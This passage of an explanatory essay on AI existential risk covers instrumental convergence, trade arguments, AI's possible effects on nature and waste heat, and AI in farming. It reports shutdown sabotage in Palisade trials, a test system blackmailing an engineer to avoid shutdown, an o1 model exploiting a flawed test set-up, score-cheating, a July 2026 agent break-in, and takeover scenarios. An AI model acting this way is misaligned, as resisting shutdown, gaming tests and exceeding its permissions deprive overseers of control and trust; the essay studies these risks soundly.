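AI cannot physically hunt people either, unless governments give it control of weapons of mass destruction, which they should refuse to do in any case. People also control its effect on the climate, because they decide how many data centres to build and how to power them. In case an AI tries to manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it, the paper recommends the kind of training and software that people already use against email fraud. It considers extinction by AI very unlikely, though not impossible, and predicts a series of "checkpoints" at which people would notice the danger growing and could step in.

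The Devonian example shows that extinctions can happen without intelligence, but Russell's argument requires only that intelligence be one way of gaining power over other species. The existence of other causes of extinction does not show that intelligence is harmless. If anything, the example makes AI slightly more worrying, because the plants wiped out other life without aiming at anything, and an AI might likewise do enormous damage without being especially clever.

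The list of three routes to extinction also omits, or at least obscures, one of the most important. People caused most recent island extinctions by introducing other species, such as rats and disease-carrying mosquitoes. An AI that helped someone make a new pathogen could likewise kill people without hunting them or competing with them for electricity.

The comparison with oxygen is also incomplete. Humans need plants to produce it, but they do not need every plant species and have wiped out hundreds. A species that others depend on can also be kept alive in captivity, as chickens are. If an AI needed human workers for another twenty years, that need would give it a reason to keep some humans working, but only for those twenty years.

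### What had changed by 2026

On resources, the 2023 argument still describes the present fairly well. Data centres use land and electricity that people could use for something else, but companies decide to build them. It is unclear whether a more independent AI would compete for resources for itself. In Mint's September 2026 article *Microsoft AI CEO*, the head of Microsoft's AI division predicts that an AI with enough agency would compete with people for computing power. His prediction concerns AI systems designed to behave like persons, which he warns against building.

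The evidence on autonomy has changed much more. The same article cites Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Across more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, even when researchers had explicitly told them not to. In the Hindustan Times, Russell describes another test, in which a system learned that an engineer was going to switch it off, found evidence of the engineer's misconduct in his email and blackmailed him. Experimenters set up these situations to see what the systems would do, so the results cannot show how often similar behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

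The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, did real damage to a company. Christiano thinks it followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large differences, but Richards and colleagues had expected AI to remain under human direction at each important step, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents did something their developers had not asked for.

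Their argument has held up best on physical automation. Christiano includes drones and robots among AI's possible advantages, and Rise for Animals quotes a documentary's claim that some factory farms already use AI to feed and slaughter animals without human help. Even if this is true, those farms still depend on people to mine metal, make chips and repair the grid. Nobody has yet built an industrial economy that could maintain itself without people, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply.

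But companies have strong commercial reasons to remove that dependence, and people are growing more dependent on AI. Russell imagines an AI spreading across the internet to avoid being switched off. He told the Hindustan Times' conference that shutting down the internet to stop it would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains failed. Harm on that scale could make people unwilling to stop an AI at a checkpoint, even if they were able to.

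### Are analogies worth using at all?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, objects to most AI risk analogies because people often present them as illustrations and then treat them as evidence. He argues that a comparison with gorillas or aliens gives listeners the impression that someone has a detailed model of how future AI will behave, when nobody does. He also objects that people choose comparisons to suit their conclusions. One writer compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee that may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy and which usually turns out well.

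Barnett expects future AI systems to be unlike wild animals, because companies will deliberately shape them for jobs that humans now do and train them on human writing, which will give them many human concepts. He also expects customers to want systems they can trust, engineers to inspect and select them, and regulation to increase as their effects grow. He does not claim this proves that all will be well. He wants people to argue directly about how AI systems work, and some of his critics reply that his extrapolation from current systems is itself an informal comparison.

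Barnett is right that the gorilla cannot show how an AI would behave. Defenders of the gorilla problem can accept this, because they expect harm on the basis of instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on the gorilla comparison. Russell explains it with a machine told to fetch coffee. It cannot do that if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would have a reason to disable its off-switch, even without a built-in survival instinct. It would also have a reason to acquire money and computing power, which help with almost any task. Bensinger and colleagues also argue from capabilities and goals. They claim that a superintelligence would probably pursue goals, that these would probably be the wrong ones, and that its abilities would make the wrong goals lethal.

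This argument assumes a machine with a fairly stable objective, but the systems that companies now sell may not have one. They learn by imitating the writing of millions of people, and Russell told the Senate that any goals they pick up this way need not be consistent. The same system may try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. By 2026, Russell was also emphasising another source of danger, that systems trained to imitate people may acquire human desires to stay alive and gain power. The blackmail experiment fits either explanation. If imitation is the cause, human history is more relevant to AI than Barnett allows, but so is human kindness, which is also plentiful in the training material.

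### Why people do not trade with ants

Some people expect that machines more powerful than humans would have a reason to deal with us peacefully, because they could trade with us. A common reply is "We don't trade with ants." Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that this reply is wrong about ants. She takes it to mean that humans are so powerful that they could simply take anything ants have.

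Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, repairing cracks, driving away other insects or just leaving people's kitchens. Nobody can get these services by force, because killing an ant does not clean a pipe. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and supposes that it would work for $5. She calculates that such a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day, based on how fast some ants strip a carcass. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

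People do not trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. They cannot explain the job or promise payment, and an ant may not remember an agreement it made five minutes earlier. Even a message as simple as "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides if ants could understand it. An AI could communicate with humans, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply.

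Grace does not conclude that humans would be safe. She accepts that AI may eventually do everything humans can, whereas ants can do many things that people cannot. Humans would then be less useful to an AI than ants could be to us. But she thinks this could happen well after AI becomes very powerful, and that even an unskilled creature can be useful if it can understand a request to get out of the way.

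Communication also does not guarantee that the stronger party will keep its word. An ant colony that agreed to leave the kitchen would have to trust the householder not to poison its new nest. Courts and police make many unequal bargains between people possible, because they usually prevent a rich buyer from taking what a poor seller owns. If an AI could defeat the courts and the police, humans would need some other reason to trust it.

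### When trade stops paying

Economists argue that a weaker party can still gain from trade even when the stronger party is better at producing everything. The argument is based on comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817. The gain depends on how much of one thing each party must give up to produce another.

An AI system that controls some machinery might be able to produce 100 units of energy or complete 10 repairs in an hour, while a person could produce one unit or complete one repair. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 units of energy for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one.

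Suppose the AI pays the person 5 units of energy for each repair. In a ten-hour day, the person does 10 repairs and earns 50 units, compared with the 10 they could have produced alone. The AI uses the hour it saves to produce 100 units and has 50 left after paying the person, so both are better off.

This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the person alive. Humans need food, water, warmth and somewhere to live, and an AI might use the same land and energy for itself. Suppose the land and energy one person needs could produce 30 units a day in their best other use, so renting them costs 30 units a day. A person who earns 50 units a day can afford this. But the AI can do a repair itself for 10 units, so it will never pay more than that, and a person who does ten repairs a day can earn at most 100 units.

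| Situation | AI's own cost per repair | Most a person can earn in a day | Daily cost of land and energy for one person | Can the person live on this work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Many more AI systems want the same land | 10 | 100 | 120 | No |
| The AI repairs things five times faster | 2 | 20 | 30 | No |

In the last row, the person still has a comparative advantage, since the AI gives up 2 units to make a repair and the person gives up only one. Both would gain from trading, but the person would starve, because comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. A person can live on trade only while the amount the AI would give up to do each unit of work itself, multiplied by the amount of work the person can do, is greater than the value of the resources the person needs.

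It also compares trade only with being left alone, and does not rule out that the stronger party could gain more by taking the weaker party's land. In the first situation, if the person owned the land, the AI would gain 50 units a day from trade and only 30 from seizing the land, so even a selfish AI would trade. At 120 units a day, it would seize the land unless something stopped it. The future value of human work is therefore crucial, and Russell is pessimistic about it. He told the Hindustan Times' conference that once machines do both physical and mental work, it is not clear that there is a "third sector" where humans could still add economic value.

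### The fate of working horses

Working horses are a better test of this reasoning than ants, because people could communicate with them well enough to put them to work. A horse could follow commands, remember a route and work for its food. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after railways and steam engines had taken over some of their jobs. Horses still ploughed fields, hauled wagons over short distances and worked in mines. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their number fell to fewer than two million by 1924.

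Clark points out that every one of those horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Farmers bought tractors, sold old horses to the slaughterhouse and bred fewer new ones, all without hostility toward the animals.

Unlike horses, many people own land, houses or shares, and landowners could become rich without working if machines competed for land. People can also vote for taxes and pensions. But these protections last only as long as someone can enforce them against the most powerful party. Even if the machines obeyed every law, people without property would need help from those who have it.

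Horses did not disappear either. Many people keep them for riding, racing and company, which a tractor cannot provide. Similarly, people might keep paying others to sing or look after children because they want a human to do it. This could support many jobs while humans still control the money. It would help much less if machines were in control, unless they also liked having humans around.

### Humans as makers

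Humans are trying to create machines that will outsmart them, "not by accident, but by design", as Campanella wrote in the Taipei Times, whereas the ancestors of gorillas did not set out to produce humans. This makes humans more like breeders than like gorillas. They can choose what to build, test it, decide whether to release it, and try to give it goals.

Russell has proposed that a machine's only goal should be to achieve what humans want, but that it should remain uncertain what that is and learn about it from their behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so would suggest that it was about to do something they did not want. Gorillas had no similar opportunity to shape the goals of the first humans.

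However, people can make something without being able to control it. Russell gives the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved because his food turned to gold. In another of his examples, people ask a superintelligence to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run many trials at once. The people designed its goal but forgot to mention something they cared about.

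Current methods also make the problem harder because engineers do not write out an AI's goals line by line. Russell told the Senate that training makes an enormous number of small adjustments to billions or trillions of numbers, and that how the finished system works inside remains largely a mystery. He added that language models may be forming their own objectives and that nobody has a way to find out what they are. Christiano argues that training rewards high scores and so produces systems that seek high scores, some of which cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

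Chicken breeders who selected for fast growth also got unhealthy birds. But a breeder who dislikes the result can stop breeding those birds, and the birds cannot prevent it. AI developers have the same control over most of their systems today, but they would lose that control if they built a system that could stop them from changing it.

### Foresight and restraint

Gorillas could not have seen the danger coming, but people have been warning about intelligent machines since at least Butler's time. In July 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 of them had signed it, warning of an enormous risk to humanity. He rejected the cynical explanation that such warnings are meant to raise share prices. Turing warned of the danger in 1951, when there were no technology companies to invest in, and Sam Altman,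 now head of OpenAI, spoke of extinction before the company existed.

The letter also weakens part of the argument that Richards and colleagues made in 2023. They suspected that most AI researchers did not believe the risk of extinction was serious, because these researchers kept working in the field and did not want governments to regulate it like nuclear power. By 2026, many people were working on systems that they publicly called dangerous. Competition can explain this even if they were sincere, since a company that stops alone, like a single pigeon hunter who stops, leaves its competitors to carry on.

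AI companies have sometimes paused training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it restarted its largest planned training run at the end of the month. In September it paused training again after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. No species that humans displaced could have stopped humans in this way. But both pauses were voluntary and came after something had gone wrong, much as whaling nations acted only when the whales were nearly gone. Humpbacks recovered because enough of them were left, but humans might not get a second chance after a failure with a superintelligence.

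Agreement beyond a single company has been harder to get. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its progress. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but Russell was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump did not. Russell thought the proposal would be inadequate if it meant only slowing down, which he compared to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that no AI system may pass until its developers have shown it is safe, as aircraft makers must do before their planes carry passengers, and he believes Amodei is really asking for this too.

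In 2019, Russell doubted that people would stop AI research to solve the gorilla problem. He estimated the economic value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars, and expected that to outweigh any philosopher's objections. A ban would also be hard to write, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will turn out to be dangerous. Stopping one training run at one company is much easier than stopping research, and so far people have managed little more than that. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they still can, and use the time to build the security and oversight they would need to stop later. If they instead built AI as fast and easily as possible, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly one in two. That estimate is his own judgement, which no record of earlier species could confirm.

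## Would an AI that killed humanity also destroy the rest of nature?

Humans have cleared forests and overfished the seas, but they still need soil to grow food, insects to pollinate crops and plants to produce oxygen. Even people who care nothing for other species have a selfish reason to stop before everything is gone. A civilisation of machines might have no such reason, since machines can run on solar power and don't need food or oxygen. If machines replaced people, they could use up what humans have had to leave alone, a danger that no human harm to nature has carried so far.

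An AI that killed everyone would still be there afterward, and it might use the ground and sunlight that forests would need to grow back. If nuclear war or runaway warming killed humanity instead, forests could grow back over the cities because nobody would be there to cut them down, and people who imagine these outcomes often take comfort in that.

### The argument from resources

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and to every other being that can feel. Whatever its goal is, the AI can achieve more of it with more energy and matter. The rest of the argument depends on this idea, called instrumental convergence.

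Living things contain matter and energy that an AI could use. Soares quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The same is true of an oak or a beetle. Soares also recalls, from a calculation he has not checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. If he is right, an AI that planned to stay for centuries would gain far more energy by covering the ground with solar panels than by burning what grew there, though either would kill the plants.

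A common reply is that an AI could go elsewhere, because Earth is tiny and the rest of the solar system has much more energy. Soares answers that an indifferent AI could harvest both, as long as what it took from Earth was worth more than the effort of collecting it. Even if it took nothing from Earth, surrounding the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would freeze the planet and kill everything on it.

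An AI collecting the sun's light could leave a gap for Earth, but in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that it would do so only if it wanted Earth to have light. He puts Earth's share at about one part in two billion, and compares giving that up to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford this, but he does not send $77 to everyone who would like it, because he would rather spend the money on something he wants.

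It is less obvious why an AI would take all the sunlight when it could run on a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's answer is partly that companies want systems that persist with hard problems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. His example of persistence is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a security test that required breaking into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test set-up, started the program itself and read out the answer. This is good evidence of persistence, but the task was limited, and the episode cannot show that a system would keep gathering energy indefinitely. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when applied to many systems. If many companies build superintelligences, a single one that kept expanding could take the sunlight even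 if most of the others had modest aims.

Soares gives a second reason why an AI might kill humans, and this one does not apply to other living things. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, applied the argument to environmental politics in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022). Torres argued that superintelligence is fundamentally an environmental risk, because it could destroy the whole biosphere for the same reasons it could kill humans. Torres compared it to climate change, which people caused by burning fuel for other purposes. In one of Torres's examples, an AI with the goal of curing cancer turns the whole planet into laboratories. Torres called for a mass movement, modelled on the climate group Extinction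 Rebellion, to demand strict regulation of research into human-level AI or, preferably, a complete halt.

Torres is right that environmentalists have a stake in this even if they care little about people. But not every reason for killing humans is also a reason for killing everything else. In another of Torres's examples, an AI that has to bring about world peace fires all the world's nuclear weapons to destroy the biosphere, because without life there can be no war. Human extinction would be enough to end war, and an AI with a more precise weapon could cause it without killing other species.

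### How much energy would overheat the planet?

Even an AI with no use for living things could make the Earth too hot for them, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before its planet became uninhabitable. Their equation allows a rough calculation for Earth, as an illustration of scale rather than a forecast, since nobody knows how much energy an economy run by AI would use or where.

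People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre, or 340 when averaged over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the other 238 watts per square metre. Over a surface of 510 trillion square metres, that makes about 120,000 terawatts, or 6,000 times what people use.

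Twelve doublings multiply a number by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so energy use would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs partway through the thirteenth doubling.

To stay at a steady temperature, a planet must radiate away as much heat as it receives. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average of about 288 kelvin (15°C) and x is the waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. When waste heat is 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, the warming is about 0.7 degrees. When it is 100 per cent, the warming is about 54 degrees. The table adds three danger levels that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research.

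| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use (terawatts) | Doublings from present use | Warming (°C) | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 6 | 0.7 | Nearly as much extra heating as greenhouse gases cause today |
| 9% | 10,000 | 9 | 6 | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 18% | 21,000 | 10 | 12 | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 72% | 87,000 | 12 | 42 | Earth begins to lose its liquid water |
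| 100% | 120,000 | 12.6 | 54 | Beyond all three danger levels |

Waste heat from energy use is minor at present, adding about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have released add 2.7. If energy use doubled six times, its waste heat would warm the planet by less than a degree, but another six or seven doublings would make the planet uninhabitable. At 2 per cent growth a year, the average since industrialisation began, energy use doubles every 35 years and would match absorbed sunlight in about 440 years. A machine economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than thirteen years.

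The amount of heat also depends on the energy source. Nuclear power and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, whereas sunlight would have reached Earth anyway. A solar panel on the ground adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. According to Balbi and Lingam, this is at most about 30 per cent of the heat that nuclear or fossil energy would add for the same amount of power. By their equation, covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees, though the lack of light would kill all plants before the heat did.

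Balbi and Lingam consider their warming figures too low, because the equation leaves out changes in the atmosphere that the heat itself would cause. A larger uncertainty is whether machines would keep most of their computers on a planet that sheds heat so poorly. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a speculative essay, proposes moving data centres into orbit to spare the biosphere. A vacuum is a good insulator, so these would need radiators of several square kilometres, and the rocket launches would also add heat. An AI that cared only about running more computers might make the same move, which would leave Earth cooler than if the computers had stayed.

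### How nature could outlast humanity

Animal advocates and people who work on AI risk have debated this question. In *Poll*, Jo (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether the next existential catastrophe was more likely than not to wipe out all animal sentience on Earth, even if it later evolved again. Jo had noticed that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe also tend to expect it to end all animal life, but that discussions of existential risk seldom address the question.

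*Humans as a threat.* An AI that killed people only because they might switch it off or build a rival would not have that reason to kill other species, and it might use a disease that infects only humans. One of the forum users, akash, expects an AI not to target most animals, and compares them to the ants whose nests people trample when they put up buildings. But construction can kill animals that nobody targets. Once humans were gone, the AI would still have its original goal and could build wherever it liked, and other species could die as a result.

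Another user, GavinRuneblade, argues that an AI would nearly always find it more efficient to take material from the Moon, asteroids and orbiting debris than to search remote islands and the deep ocean. The tiny amount of useful material on Pitcairn Island might not be worth collecting for a very long time. He therefore thinks an AI is unlikely to kill all animals, but that the loss of more than 98 per cent of animal sentience is more likely than not. An ecocentrist would still consider that outcome terrible, because almost every ecosystem on Earth would be lost.

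The user tylermjohn imagines an AI that takes apart Mercury and Venus to build solar collectors but leaves some strange animals alive around volcanic vents on the ocean floor, which are heated from inside the Earth. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because the AI would probably also want Earth's minerals and would have no reason to mine carefully.

In 2024, forum critics of a similar argument doubted that an AI could use most of the planet. Earth consists mainly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and an industry might run out of rarer elements long before it had used up the common ones. After billions of years of evolution, life still uses only a tiny fraction of Earth's carbon. Critics also pointed out that astronomers should be able to detect a galaxy full of star-covering machines, but have not found one. This is evidence against such machines being common, but humans might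 be the first to build them. An AI also would not need to dismantle the Earth to destroy its ecosystems, which occupy only a thin layer at the surface.

Paul Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. Keeping Earth liveable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would make almost no difference to it in the long run. He thinks pollution from a rush to industrialise is a more plausible danger to Earth's climate than a Dyson sphere.

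But the delay could matter a great deal if several AIs were competing. A few days' lead might let one of them take a much larger share of the available resources, even though rushing would barely increase the total. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. The same reasoning applies to rainforests and coral reefs, which would be safer under one secure AI than under several at war.

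Sparing Earth would take so few resources that even a slight preference for doing so could be enough to make an AI do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would spend much more on preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thinks preferences form in a messy way, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care about living things at all.

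Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. Soares also warns that an AI with some fondness for humans might keep only an imitation of them. He compares this to people preserving nature but changing it deeply to suit their taste or to stop wild animals suffering. An AI that liked birdsong might keep a few songbirds and get rid of the rest of the forest.

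An AI might learn to protect nature more easily than humanity, because people write a great deal about conservation and preserving wild places as they are is a fairly simple goal compared with giving humans a good future. A partly misaligned AI could conceivably want to protect forests but regard people as dangerous to them. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AI trained on human culture might learn a general rule against interfering with beings that already exist, without any wish to create more of them, and this rule might cover animals as well as people. But human culture also includes a great deal of writing in which animals are simply resources.

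A disaster that killed humanity might also shut down the AI involved. An AI could help someone release a deadly disease, or kill everyone itself, while it still depended on people to keep its power on. That dependence gives the rest of nature some protection, but less as people hand over more physical work to robots.

### If only humans vanished

If the machines failed when humanity died, farm animals would be in immediate danger. Broiler chickens live in sheds where machines supply their food, water and fresh air, so most would die within days of a power cut. Cattle and sheep on pasture would last longer. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a self-described draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on Alan Weisman's 2007 book *The World Without Us* for its prediction that predators would kill most domestic animals, but dogs and horses would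 become more like their wild ancestors. Chickens already live wild on Kauaʻi, so the species would probably survive even though the fast-growing broiler would not.

If an AI killed humanity, the billions of animals on farms at the time would die terribly. But no more would be bred for farming, and the slaughter and experiments on animals would end.

The result would be mixed for wild species. Trees would return to much of the land that people now farm, and large mammals would probably become more common. But the rats and mosquitoes that people brought to islands would remain, with nobody to trap them or keep them away from the last native birds. Carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warmer for centuries. Some species that survive only because people breed them in zoos would disappear almost at once.

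It is hard to say whether there would be more wild animals in total, though animal advocates often assume there would be many more. The draft cites a very cautious estimate by the writer Brian Tomasik that humans have reduced wild animal numbers by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. If a billion billion sentient animals are alive at any time, which is one of the higher estimates, 5 per cent is 50 million billion, far more than the number of animals on farms. Most would be insects and other small creatures, so the figure means little to anyone who doubts that insects feel.

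Fishing may have increased the total number of fish, perhaps because boats remove large fish that eat smaller ones. If so, there would be fewer fish if fishing ended. Large plant-eaters, if they returned, might also reduce the number of small animals by eating some of their food. The draft's author became less certain about what human extinction would mean for animals while writing it, and had not looked at much ecological research. Even the direction of some of these changes is still unknown.

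Human extinction would not necessarily end animal farming permanently. Earth could remain habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for another species to develop technology and start farming animals in sheds.

### What are the chances?

A person can believe that an AI that killed every human would also destroy nature, and still think AI is unlikely to kill every human. In the 2024 debate, one forum user put the chance of nature surviving below 0.1 per cent if AI killed all humans, and a critic put it at around 1 per cent. The critic put the chance much higher, in the tens of percentage points, if AI killed most humans but kept a small number alive. Both were guessing, but they disagreed far less about what would follow extinction than about whether a catastrophe would go that far.

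In Jo's poll, Michael Dickens estimated about a 90 per cent chance that an existential catastrophe would come from AI, and about an 80 per cent chance that an AI that killed all humans would also kill all sentient animals. If every AI catastrophe killed all humans, multiplying these estimates would give a 72 per cent chance that an existential catastrophe would come from AI and kill all sentient animals.

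But AI could permanently take control away from people and leave them at least as well off as they are now. Another user, Denkenberger, pointed out that Bostrom would probably count this as an existential catastrophe, though Ord might not. Dickens agreed that a gradual loss of control would probably leave animals alive, and lowered his estimate. If, for example, half of all AI catastrophes were of this peaceful kind, the 72 per cent would fall to 36, and the answer to the poll would change from yes to no even if nobody changed their mind about what an AI that killed humanity would do to animals. Jo replied that the question was meant to be about disasters involving death and destruction.

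Estimates of what AI would do after seizing power vary widely. Christiano thinks there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Another commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest. The commenter later reduced the first figure to about 20 per cent, which implies about a 13 per cent chance that the AI would kill everyone. If Dickens's original 80 per cent also applies, the chance that a takeover would kill all humans and all sentient animals is about 11 per cent. This estimate combines guesses by people who were answering different questions, and it leaves out the possibility that a few people would survive in a sealed habitat on an otherwise dead planet.

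Yudkowsky and Soares would reject such a low figure. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on their book's website, they write that rushing to build smarter-than-human AI will most likely end with the AI consuming the Earth for resources and wiping out humanity in the process. They compare the chance of a kinder outcome to the chance of a miracle cure for someone who drinks poison.

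Nature is in most danger if machines can maintain themselves, care nothing for living things and keep expanding on Earth. The last condition is especially uncertain. One of Soares's critics argues that real-world growth usually levels off as it runs into shortages of energy, materials, space and cooling. But the harm to nature depends heavily on when it levels off. If the machines ran on nuclear power and stopped expanding after five doublings of today's energy use, their waste heat would warm the planet by less than half a degree. After ten doublings, large parts of the planet would be too hot for most mammals.

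## Could AI continue and enlarge the harm humans already do?

Even without superintelligence or misaligned goals, AI that stays under human control could help people raise more chickens, catch more fish and clear more land. Human activity already threatens much of the nonhuman world, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points out, so AI for industry and commerce could have catastrophic results if its developers ignore other species. On this view, AI is a tool like the chainsaw or the railway, and the people who use it are responsible for what it does.

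### Decisive and accumulative risk

Stories about AI catastrophe usually involve a single event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the risk of such an abrupt, large-scale existential catastrophe "decisive risk". She contrasts it with "accumulative risk", in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

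Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and constant surveillance has destroyed people's trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these problems, but each leaves it less able to deal with the next.

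Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may be irreversible. A shallow lake can fail in a similar way. Fertiliser may wash in from farms for decades while the water stays clear, because plants on the bottom hold down the mud and take up nutrients. Then a storm uproots some of the plants, algae cloud the water, and the remaining plants die for lack of light. Reducing the fertiliser to the previous year's level will not bring them back.

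Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and each disruption reduces that capacity by 2 per cent. After 35 disruptions it can absorb only about 49. A shock of 50, which it would once have survived easily, now destroys it, and people will probably blame that shock rather than the disruptions that weakened the society.

Ecologists have seen lakes fail like this, but nobody has seen it happen to a global civilisation, and Kasirzadeh's story is a thought experiment about the collapse of human society. The comparison works well for species and ecosystems, which can seem healthy until they fail. It works less well for farm animals, whose lives can be terrible in a stable society, and a more resilient economy would keep the broiler sheds running for longer.

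### Farming, fishing and mining

Some farms already use microphones to detect coughing in pigs and cameras to estimate the animals' weight. This monitoring can help a sick pig get treatment sooner. It also lets fewer workers look after more animals, and it may let a farmer crowd them more closely before disease becomes too expensive. The company behind a 26-storey pig farm in Ezhou, China, planned to produce 1.2 million pigs a year in two towers, with automatic feeding run from a control room.

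Better monitoring can improve each animal's life and still increase total suffering. If it made each pig suffer 10 per cent less, but cheaper pork led farmers to raise 15 per cent more pigs, total suffering would rise by 3.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed a similar effect in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had led people to burn more coal.

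Tuna crews set rafts adrift with sonar buoys that estimate how many fish have gathered underneath and send the figures by satellite. Researchers in Spain have trained AI models to make these estimates more accurate. In the nineteenth century, the telegraph similarly helped pigeon hunters find flocks to kill, and better tuna estimates could lead to overfishing if catch limits are weak.

AI can also make it profitable to extract resources that companies would otherwise leave in the ground. If copper sells for $8,000 a tonne, no company will open a mine where extraction costs $9,000 a tonne. An AI system that cut the cost by a fifth, to $7,200, would make the mine profitable, and the company would clear the forest above it. Some of that copper might be used to build clean power that replaces coal, so the overall effect on wildlife could be good or bad.

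### Data centres

AI also has an environmental footprint of its own. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expects them to use about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this use, though it is driving much of the growth. The share of electricity that data centres use varies widely between countries. They used 4.4 per cent of the electricity in the United States in 2023, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and about a fifth of Ireland's.

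The agency estimates that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water power stations use to generate their electricity. Farming uses thousands of times as much. But a data centre in a dry region may draw on the same aquifer as a town or a wetland, and could leave them short of water even though data centres use relatively little globally.

Data centres take up little land, but supplying their power can take much more. If a hectare of solar panels produces half a gigawatt-hour a year, supplying 945 terawatt-hours a year would take about 1.9 million hectares, or 0.04 per cent of the land people now farm. For now, AI probably threatens far more habitat through how people use it than through the space and power it needs.

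### Possible gains

AI could also reduce some of these harms. Companies that grow meat from animal cells are using it to search for cheaper nutrients for the cells. If cultured meat became cheaper than chicken, it could spare more animals than any welfare law has. But few shops stock it, and several American states have banned its sale. AI could also lower the price of ordinary chicken, which would make it harder for cultured meat to compete.

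AI is already useful for monitoring. In 2024, researchers who used it to search satellite images reported that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. A government that wants to catch illegal fishing boats can use maps made this way.

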